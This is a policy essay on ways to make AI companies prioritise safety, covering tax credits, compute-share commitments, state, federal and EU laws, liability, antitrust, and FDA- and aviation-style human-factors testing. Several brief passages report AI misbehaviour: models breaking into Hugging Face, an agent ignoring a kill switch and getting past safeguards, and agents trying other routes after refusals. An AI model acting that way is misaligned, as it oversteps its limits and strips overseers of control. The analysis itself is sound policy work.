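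Governments could help pay for safety research instead of requiring companies to do it. A tax credit lets a company subtract part of what it spends on certain work from its tax bill. With a 20% credit, a company that already spent $1.6 billion a year on safety research would save $320 million without doing anything new. The government could avoid most of this waste by giving the credit only for increases in spending. But a company without taxable profits would gain nothing immediately unless the government paid the credit in cash. A credit would also give every company a reason to relabel capability work as safety.

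Public grants avoid much of the relabelling problem because the funder chooses the projects. They suit research that every company would like a rival to pay for, and long studies of users that no company wants to run. Companies might respond by doing less themselves. If the government paid for four units of safety research and a company then dropped three of its own, the total would rise by only one. Neither grants nor tax credits slow capability research, so they appeal more to people who think safety research lacks money than to people who think it lacks time.

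### Shares in other industries and the 25% proposal

Some laws already require companies to spend a minimum share of their revenue on particular purposes. Since 2000 Brazil has required electricity distributors to put 1% of their net revenue into research and energy efficiency, though a 2021 law diverted some of the money to lowering electricity bills. American health insurers must spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums, depending on the market, on medical care and improving its quality. Those that fall short must pay refunds, which have totaled billions of dollars. But some insurers counted general overheads as quality improvement, so in 2022 the government specified that only direct costs qualify.

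An AI company could do much the same with a safety share, and it would be harder to catch because the company writes its own logs, while an auditor can check an insurer's largest costs against bills from hospitals and doctors.

In a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that AI companies commit to devoting 25% of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The share would rise with further gains in capability. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power, where ptd writes that at least 20–30% of a plant's capital cost often goes to safety, and is the midpoint of that range.

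ptd derives the 205 by comparing two disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from arguably the worst AI attack so far, the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points, so a rise of 36 points, to 205, is about seven doublings. That multiplies the damage by nearly 150, to roughly the scale of Chernobyl.

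ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. The five points come from an old relationship between the index and the length of tasks that models can complete, and a model that can work twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

The nuclear comparison is even weaker. The 20–30% is a share of the cost of building a plant, and it pays for features such as containment buildings and backup cooling. The closest equivalents at an AI company are misuse filters, monitors and secure data centres, not research. Nuclear regulators also specified which accidents a reactor must withstand rather than a percentage to spend, and builders then spent what was needed to meet those requirements. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece, credits the nuclear industry's improvement to technical standards, scrutiny by peers, shared information and outside oversight.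 It adds that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms.

Like any other percentage, the proposed 25% is ambiguous unless the total is specified. For the sample company, 25% of all compute would be 25 units, and 25% of research compute would be 17. ptd concedes that 25% is far too little, since AI that outperforms top human experts might arrive at 210 points, but hopes that companies would accept it and so set a precedent for stricter rules. The possible precedent is a better argument for the proposal than the nuclear figure. A commitment with a number and a trigger is also easier to enforce than a general promise, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

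### Waiting for a danger threshold

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would also have the government intervene only after companies cross a risk threshold. Its *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that the government first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI more quickly.

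Fist and colleagues aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so they favour measures that would have small downsides, or clear benefits, even if the danger never arose. They also want the measures to target only serious and irreversible harms, and to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, putting careful companies at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that a few companies could use to gain power.

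This approach leaves companies alone while their research is harmless, but the incentives might have to be large. If Anthropic had the sample company's allocation and cut capability from 66% of its compute to 20%, it would move about $18 billion of compute a year to other uses. It could earn some of that back by using the freed chips to serve customers, but it would expect compensation for falling behind any rival that refused the offer. It may also be hard to tell when a company has reached the threshold, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's July models suggest.

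Fist and colleagues warn that their strategy will be impossible without preparation now. They want faster development of technology for verifying what companies do, and laws on how companies manage and report the risks of automated research. They point to the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from models used internally, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports would help the government decide whether companies had crossed the threshold. To check that companies then moved their resources, the government would also need records of how they had used their chips beforehand, which a company could not reliably reconstruct if it hadn't kept logs.

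## Conditions on training and release, and liability

A safety gate can change a company's priorities without setting its spending, because it makes evidence of safety worth money. Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a day, and the company needs 60 days to prove that it meets the standard. The wait costs $1.2 billion in lost sales. If another $200 million of safety research would halve the wait, the company would come out $400 million ahead. It would gain even more by finding a lenient examiner, so the gate's effect depends heavily on who runs the test and what happens to a company that fails.

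### Laws in force

California's main AI safety law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it tests for and addresses catastrophic risks, and must summarise its test results when it releases a new model. About every three months, it must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

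No official has to approve a model before release. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, but the fine is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic spends that much on compute about every 13 minutes. An earlier version of the bill allowed fines of up to $10 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis.

SB 53 makes the promises in a company's framework enforceable, but the company writes them. It can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A vague framework is also harder to violate than a strict one. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that companies will prepare one document for the law and use another for their real decisions.

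SB 53 may also not cover some important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ training calculations. If his figures include all the calculations the law counts, Anthropic could release those models without the reports the law requires. California's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition.

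The reporting rules can also miss incidents. A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody was when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in might still qualify under a clause about models that deceive their developer, although that clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts in September how to extend the definition to incidents like this one.

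California has begun investigating without waiting for a new definition. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the state had demanded information from OpenAI in a formal inquiry into the break-in. A subpoena can uncover facts that a company would leave out of a published framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same model, with a shorter reporting deadline and a new state oversight office. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the laws of California and Illinois as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to MLex (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported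 that law.

The European Union's AI Act has set duties for developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and its timetable allows the European Commission to start fining them in August 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, must generally also notify the Commission, test the models against attack, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

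| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
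| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million, enough to justify a good deal of safety work. The European Commission can also examine a model and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. But companies don't need permission to release a model in Europe, so the law will change their priorities only if they expect the Commission to use these powers.

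### Auditors without compulsory audits

In September 2026 California also passed two laws on who may audit AI systems. SB 813 lets the state certify "independent verification organisations" but states that no developer has to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of auditors. Auditors may not check their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who had major responsibility at the company for the audited matter within the past year (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*).

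The company being audited can still pay the auditor, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings, but an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign those rated well to companies at random, and that the industry pay them from a common fund.

The main attraction of a voluntary audit is legal protection. Under SB 813, an audit is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Newsom may want more than voluntary audits. His September order brought forward several of the deadlines and asked experts to recommend by 16 November whether the state should place verifiers inside companies, have them check the documents SB 53 requires, and make companies build an emergency shutdown. Compulsory checks inside companies would affect daily work much more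 than a register of auditors does.

### Washington's unwritten gate

The United States has no federal law requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents. Under an executive order in June 2026, the government would set up a voluntary scheme for seeing leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any intention to license them. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice.

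For 19 days, this was a stricter control than anything in the state laws. But a company can't prepare for a test without knowing what it involves. In September MLex reported criticism of the administration for keeping the details of its voluntary scheme private. Fear of another withdrawal might make companies more careful, or it might lead them to spend more on good relations with officials.

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September has even less force. It calls for safety protocols and internal monitoring teams, but the White House did not directly answer when the Associated Press asked how it would check on them. In the report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, noted that companies' voluntary commitments under President Biden had at least included specific guidelines for tests and reports.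 David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

### What Congress could require

The proposals for a national law differ most in what would stop a company and who would decide.

| Proposal | What would stop a company | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary |
| Sanders-Casar ban | An attempt to build superintelligence | Congress, in advance |
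| Amodei's outline | Unacceptable risk, or new capabilities without matching safety | A government agency |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| OpenAI's proposal | Passing an agreed limit on ability without adequate safeguards | Not settled, but companies would agree on the limits |

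Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July with four colleagues. The bill would require the reports that Fist and colleagues welcomed and, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, audits suited to a company's revenue and resources. A new Commerce Department official could license the auditors. A company that defied an order to suspend development could face civil or criminal penalties. The routine audits would probably influence spending more than the emergency power to order a suspension, because a company might expect never to face such an order.

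The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, would make developers maintain ways to suspend or shut down their advanced systems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent ignored a kill switch and got past several other safeguards before people stopped it manually. A law that required only that a switch exist would add paperwork without ensuring that the switch works. If an outside body had to test the switch regularly against the newest agents, companies would have to do research to keep it working.

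The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar carries a prison term of up to 20 years, so it could drastically change companies' priorities. But it would be difficult to apply in practice, because it defines superintelligence by what a system can do, and a company can't be sure what a model can do until it has trained it. Prosecutors would need an earlier warning sign, such as the amount of compute or the results of the previous model.

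### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compared AI models to aircraft and proposed that the government be able to block their release. His outline of 30 November is much stricter and would let the government block training and internal use as well. The Hugging Face break-in, which began in internal tests, is a good reason for extending the government's power in this way.

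Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would then test the model. Other evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to Diario TI, Amodei bases this arrangement on banking supervision. Under the fourth principle, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Under the fifth, a company could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety had improved to match. An agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values.

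The wait is easy to check with a date and a record of which models the company's researchers use, but someone still has to judge which models are "significantly" more capable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time each measure would gain if it applied throughout the coming acceleration.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
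|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, as at Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures are medians from a speculative model with wide uncertainty. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. Even so, it gains much less time than the year Dean and Larsen expect from capping capability research at 15% of compute. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to one model postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

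Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. Unlike a cap, which slows even companies with excellent safeguards, a threshold restrains only companies whose safety work has fallen behind, which gives them a direct reason to do more of it. But a threshold requires somebody to judge whether a model is safe enough, and Westover and Sheffield think nobody can yet do that reliably. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, they warn that dangerous development could continue "with a stamp of approval".

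Suppose an agency examines 100 models, of which five are dangerous. Its tests catch four of the five but also wrongly flag one safe model in ten. The agency would block about 14 models, roughly ten of them by mistake, and still let a dangerous one through. If it demanded stronger evidence before blocking anything, it would block fewer safe models but miss more dangerous ones. Lifland accepts that such decisions will be contested, but would still rather have the government make them than the companies. That seems right when a company would gain billions from a favourable decision. The risk of error is also a reason to combine thresholds with a wait or a cap, which would provide extra time even when the tests are wrong.

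### The bill Anthropic lobbied for

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed, is much weaker than what its chief executive's essay proposes. An outside evaluator who saw a serious danger would report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could stop the release only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could stop it.

Anthropic told Politico that the bill represents the framework it published in June, but that framework was broader. It suggested that an agency could also act if a company failed to publish its reports, chose a poor evaluator, or denied the evaluator enough time or access. These failures are much easier to prove than an approaching catastrophe. The framework also called for fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

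Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says Anthropic has so far supported only one federal bill, which did none of what the essay describes. According to Common Dreams, the draft bill would also have overridden some state laws. Amodei now says federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states can add to, and promises to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes a fair test of writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it.

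The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticized OpenAI's June plan for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure danger or choose the assessors. If Congress adopted the override first, state rules would stop applying to companies before the national ones worked.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

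On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. The typical probability is a geometric mean, found by multiplying the probabilities for n words and taking the nth root. Perplexity is easy to calculate and leaves little room for dispute, so it could be a clear trigger for conditions on training or release.

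Kaplan replied for Anthropic that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face break-in. Kaplan's objection is to the measure, so a limit based on a broad set of tests would partly avoid it, although companies can train for tests too.

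### Paying for harm

Liability gives the company even more discretion. It doesn't have to pass a test, but it can be required to compensate the people it injures. In most cases the injured person has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, which the law applies to some unusually dangerous activities, the company has to pay even if it was careful.

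Amodei wants to keep the ordinary fault-based rule for liability. He says that obeying AI regulations shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, and that lawsuits alone can't ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz are working on a bill whose drafts would reportedly make companies legally responsible for reducing their models' harms.

Liability works best when the company can pay the damages. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so it has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that it could never pay. If courts make the company pay as much as it can, a precaution that lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point saves the company, on average, at most 1 percent of its worth, however large the damages are.

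| | $100 billion disaster | $20 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the precaution to society | $1 billion | $200 billion |
| Value to a company worth $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Value to a company worth $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |

The large company has good reason to prevent the smaller disaster. It would refuse to spend more than $10 billion to prevent the larger one, although society should be willing to spend 20 times as much. The small company would refuse to spend even $200 million to prevent either disaster. Liability therefore restrains poor companies less than rich ones, which weakens the argument that it is a fairer substitute for audits.

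As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that when a company causes a small harm that could easily have been enormous, courts could add punitive damages to reflect the risk of the larger disaster. If a break-in that cost $1 million had carried a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the company would owe an extra $100 million. The company could pay that amount, though not the cost of the full disaster, so it would have a reason to prevent near misses. But no court knows how to measure the chance that a small harm would have become a disaster.

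Insurance could make AI companies pay each year for the risk of a future lawsuit. An insurer that charged less for isolated test systems or good monitoring would give a company an immediate return on them, and it would send its own inspectors. Lawmakers could make cover compulsory, as they do for cars. But AI insurers have only a handful of past accidents to learn from, compared with millions for car insurers, and one faulty model could cause claims from thousands of customers at once.

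American law makes nuclear reactor operators buy private insurance and then share the cost of a serious accident at any of their plants. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. The arrangement gives every operator a stake in its rivals' safety, which AI companies now mostly lack. Yet the total would cover only about 2% of the $700 billion in damage that ptd attributes to Chernobyl. No insurance pool could pay for the loss of human control over AI, so the worst dangers still need rules that apply before any harm occurs.

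Some plaintiffs want courts to act in advance as well. On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five AI developers under California's laws on unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, a decision that Congress has avoided. They cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger.

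### Directors and whistleblowers

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. This duty protects directors who choose safety over profit but seldom requires them to make that choice. Members of the public generally can't sue to enforce the purpose. A board may also lack practical power over its executives. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he returned within days.

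Employees are often the first to know that a company has broken its promises. SB 53 forbids retaliation against those who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large companies to provide an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees, such as chip engineers, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

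Three OpenAI researchers said in October that the company had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Wider protection for whistleblowers would help settle such disputes and impose very little burden. It would let employees expose bad priorities, but would not make companies set better ones.

### When rivals agree to slow down

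Antitrust law usually forbids competitors from agreeing on how much to produce. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement. The subscribers argue that they would get worse products for their money.

Public statements alone are weak evidence of an illegal agreement, because several companies can reach the same opinion independently. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. A private deal to delay the next models would be much riskier legally. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, so good intentions would be unlikely to protect AI companies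 that made such a deal.

A letter from New York lawmakers, published by the New York State Assembly, calls for a coordinated slowdown under an immediate "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the companies would negotiate jointly and outsiders could verify. But The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He has asked for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman says that safety work need not wait for one.

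Both may be right, because they could be talking about different things. Companies can already publish safety research, let in evaluators or slow down on their own, but agreeing on a common speed limit is harder. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this, and most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense, since companies allowed to discuss release dates might also discuss prices. Regulators could tell companies in guidance which information they may share, but that guidance would not bind private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers. A law that set the speed limit would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would not need to agree on one.

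### The new Congress

Voters would probably welcome stricter rules. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, cites a finding that four in five people, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep safety rules even if doing so slows development. Neither result shows whether people would accept higher prices or a long wait for better medicine. Wiblin also ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the issues that drove the November elections.

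Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 of the 435 in the House. If they all supported an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives.

Four looks achievable. Cruz is helping to draft a bill, Senator Josh Hawley has demanded answers from OpenAI about Hugging Face, and a Republican co-wrote the Kill Switch Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reported calls for action from several others in September. A veto is the larger obstacle, because Trump calls the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". If the old Congress doesn't pass the Frontier Act and the Kill Switch Act before it ends in early January, both bills will lapse and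 their supporters will have to start again.

Wiblin expects the easiest measures to be stronger security for models, tighter export controls and perhaps incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches. Congress could attach funding for CAISI, the likely home of federal AI regulation, to a defence or budget bill that Trump would find hard to veto. None of these measures would make a company slow down, though a well-funded agency could develop the tests needed for any later conditions on training or release.

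Wiblin thinks it would take another shock, at least as alarming as the Hugging Face incident, to win over Trump or enough Republicans to override him. In the angry weeks afterwards, lawmakers who know little about AI might pass whatever bill was ready. He therefore wants experts to draft good legislation now, and California to act in the meantime. Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state AI rules, but California and Illinois have passed new ones since.

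## Rules on how AI products are designed for people

Most proposed conditions on training and releasing AI models depend on what the models can do. A law can also require a company to show, before release, that people can use its product safely. Makers of medical devices and airliners have worked under such rules for years, and a few AI laws now contain weaker versions.

### How a medical device is tested on people

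The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) explains how makers should look for "use errors", potentially harmful mistakes people make when using a device. The guidance isn't binding, but the FDA expects evidence from human testing when mistakes could cause serious harm. The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026 without changing its core expectations, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

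For an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein, the process works like this:

1. The maker describes who will use the pump, where, and with how much training. Nurses and patients at home count as separate groups.
2. It lists the tasks, the mistakes people could make and the harm that could follow. A task is critical if getting it wrong could cause serious harm. Severity matters more than probability here, because nobody can reliably predict how often people will make a given mistake.
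3. It tries early versions on people and fixes the problems while changes are still cheap.
4. It removes hazards by design where possible, for example with connectors that fit only the right tube. Alarms and safety locks come next. Written warnings and training come last, because people forget them.
5. It tests the final design on at least 15 people from each group, normally excluding its own employees. They carry out every critical task in realistic conditions without help, and the testers then interview them about mistakes and near misses.
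6. It traces each dangerous mistake to its cause, changes the design and tests again. The FDA won't accept a promise to fix a harmful flaw in the next version.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three people testing a pump start to flush its line while the line is still attached to the patient. Two others avoid the mistake but find the same screen confusing. The company redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the mistake in the next test.

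The minimum of 15 comes from a study of 60 software users, in which groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average. Such a test is meant to find faults rather than measure how common they are. Testing 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing a mistake that one user in ten would make, and a 14% chance of revealing one that one in a hundred would make. Even a test this small would have exposed the weakness of Anthropic's approval requests, since about 13 of the 15 would have let the dangerous command through.

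Since August 2026 the FDA has also sorted applications into three levels. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) illustrates these with changes to existing products. A pump given a larger drug reservoir needs a written explanation but no new test, while a pump whose black-and-white screen is replaced with a colour touch screen needs a full test. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions*, expects that more companies may have to run tests now that the need for testing comes up in every application.

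### Cockpits that help pilots catch mistakes

Airliner makers must show that trained crews can safely perform all the tasks their cockpit equipment is meant for. The American rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, requires clear controls and information, predictable equipment, and a way for the crew to intervene. *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, the rule's current text in eCFR, also requires the equipment to help crews manage errors that a maker can reasonably expect, as far as practicable, though this requirement doesn't cover malicious or reckless acts. Europe adopted nearly the same rule in 2006, seven years before the United States.

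The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), which introduced the American rule, discusses a pilot who ignores a real warning because it looks like another false alarm. The aircraft maker Cessna questioned whether designers should have to deal with this. The FAA replied that frequent false alarms can be a design fault of the kind the rule is meant to address. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's approval requests had a design fault when testers stopped refusing dangerous commands after dozens of harmless ones.

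There is little hard evidence on what these rules cost or achieve. The FDA says many makers have found that human-factors work reduces expensive changes after launch, but it gives no figures. The FAA expected its rule to add neither costs nor safety, because manufacturers already intended to meet the European rule. But Cessna predicted substantial costs for specialists and paperwork, and the electronics maker Garmin said very few applicants had truly complied with the European rule.

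The FAA reports that crew performance and error were significant factors in most airliner accidents. That is a good reason to have a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule works. The American rule was almost four years old when the FAA certified the 737 MAX, whose pilots didn't know about a crucial piece of software. The MAX was an update of a 1960s design, and changes to older aircraft don't always have to meet the newest rules.

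### What Europe requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law, makers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong
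- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, so nobody can enforce Article 14 yet.

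Article 14 could apply to general-purpose agents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that many providers mention recruitment or legal research in their marketing. If the final guidelines keep this approach, a frontier company will have to limit what it advertises or design the product for oversight. However, the guidelines won't bind the courts.

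Unlike the FDA's process, Article 14 doesn't itself require a company to test whether overseers catch mistakes. A maker could provide a stop button and a warning about overreliance, then cite both as evidence of good design, even if users approved most of the dangerous commands. The FDA treats warnings as a last resort.

The 2026 amendments also softened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. But the amendments strengthened enforcement against frontier companies. The EU's AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect offices, demand access to a system, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue for each day a company defies certain orders. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is up to about $2.7 million a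 day.

### Manipulation and companion chatbots

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability in harmful ways. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

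Companion apps that make users feel guilty about saying goodbye might still fall outside the rules. Their messages are deliberate and succeed in prolonging conversations, but ten more minutes of conversation is hardly significant harm. A regulator would have a stronger case if it could show that the messages had kept a depressed user awake night after night, but that would take a long study of a kind companies seldom run. A company whose model flattered users by accident could argue that it had no manipulative purpose.

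A newer ban covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. It starts on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amending regulation sets a more practical test, under which a company can break the ban without intending to if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks adequate safeguards. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for emotional manipulation, although manipulation is much harder to define than a sexual image.

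California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, among others. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must publish a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must by default, at least every three hours, remind the user that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break. From July 2027 they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

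New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for users at risk of suicide and a reminder every three hours, but for adults as well as children. The state's attorney general enforces it.

Both laws rely heavily on notices. Cheng and colleagues found that people who knew a flattering reply came from an AI were just as swayed by it, so a reminder may do little about bad advice. In the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, people used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, so few of them would have seen a reminder that appears after three hours. It might still help the heaviest users. An early version of SB 243 would also have changed the product itself, by making operators take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement.

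### A human-factors file for an AI agent

Suppose a law required an FDA-style file for an imaginary agent that reads email, buys things and edits documents.

| Part of the file | What the company might include |
|---|---|
| Users and settings | Office workers, programmers, teenagers and people over 70, including people using a phone while distracted |
| Interface | Every screen, plus samples of the messages the agent writes |
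| Known problems | Users approve requests without reading them, and the agent tries another route after a refusal |
| Critical tasks | Refusing a wrong payment, noticing that private data is about to leave, stopping the agent, undoing a deletion |
| Safeguards, best first | Block the action or make it reversible, then pause before large payments, then explain the risk |
| Final test | 15 people from each of the four groups, with harmful requests hidden late in a long session |
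| Remaining risk | Mistakes that people still made, and why the company couldn't prevent them |

Paying the 60 participants $200 each would cost $12,000. Even if staff and preparation cost another $120,000, Anthropic spends the total on compute in less than two minutes, so time would matter more than money to a company that size.

Medical devices are an imperfect comparison for AI agents, partly because a pump has only a few purposes and customers keep finding new uses for an agent. The company could partly solve this by testing kinds of action, such as spending, sending, deleting and sharing. For example, a test of whether people can stop a deletion is useful whether the files are holiday photographs or tax records. But this approach would miss harmful advice, because its danger depends on the subject.

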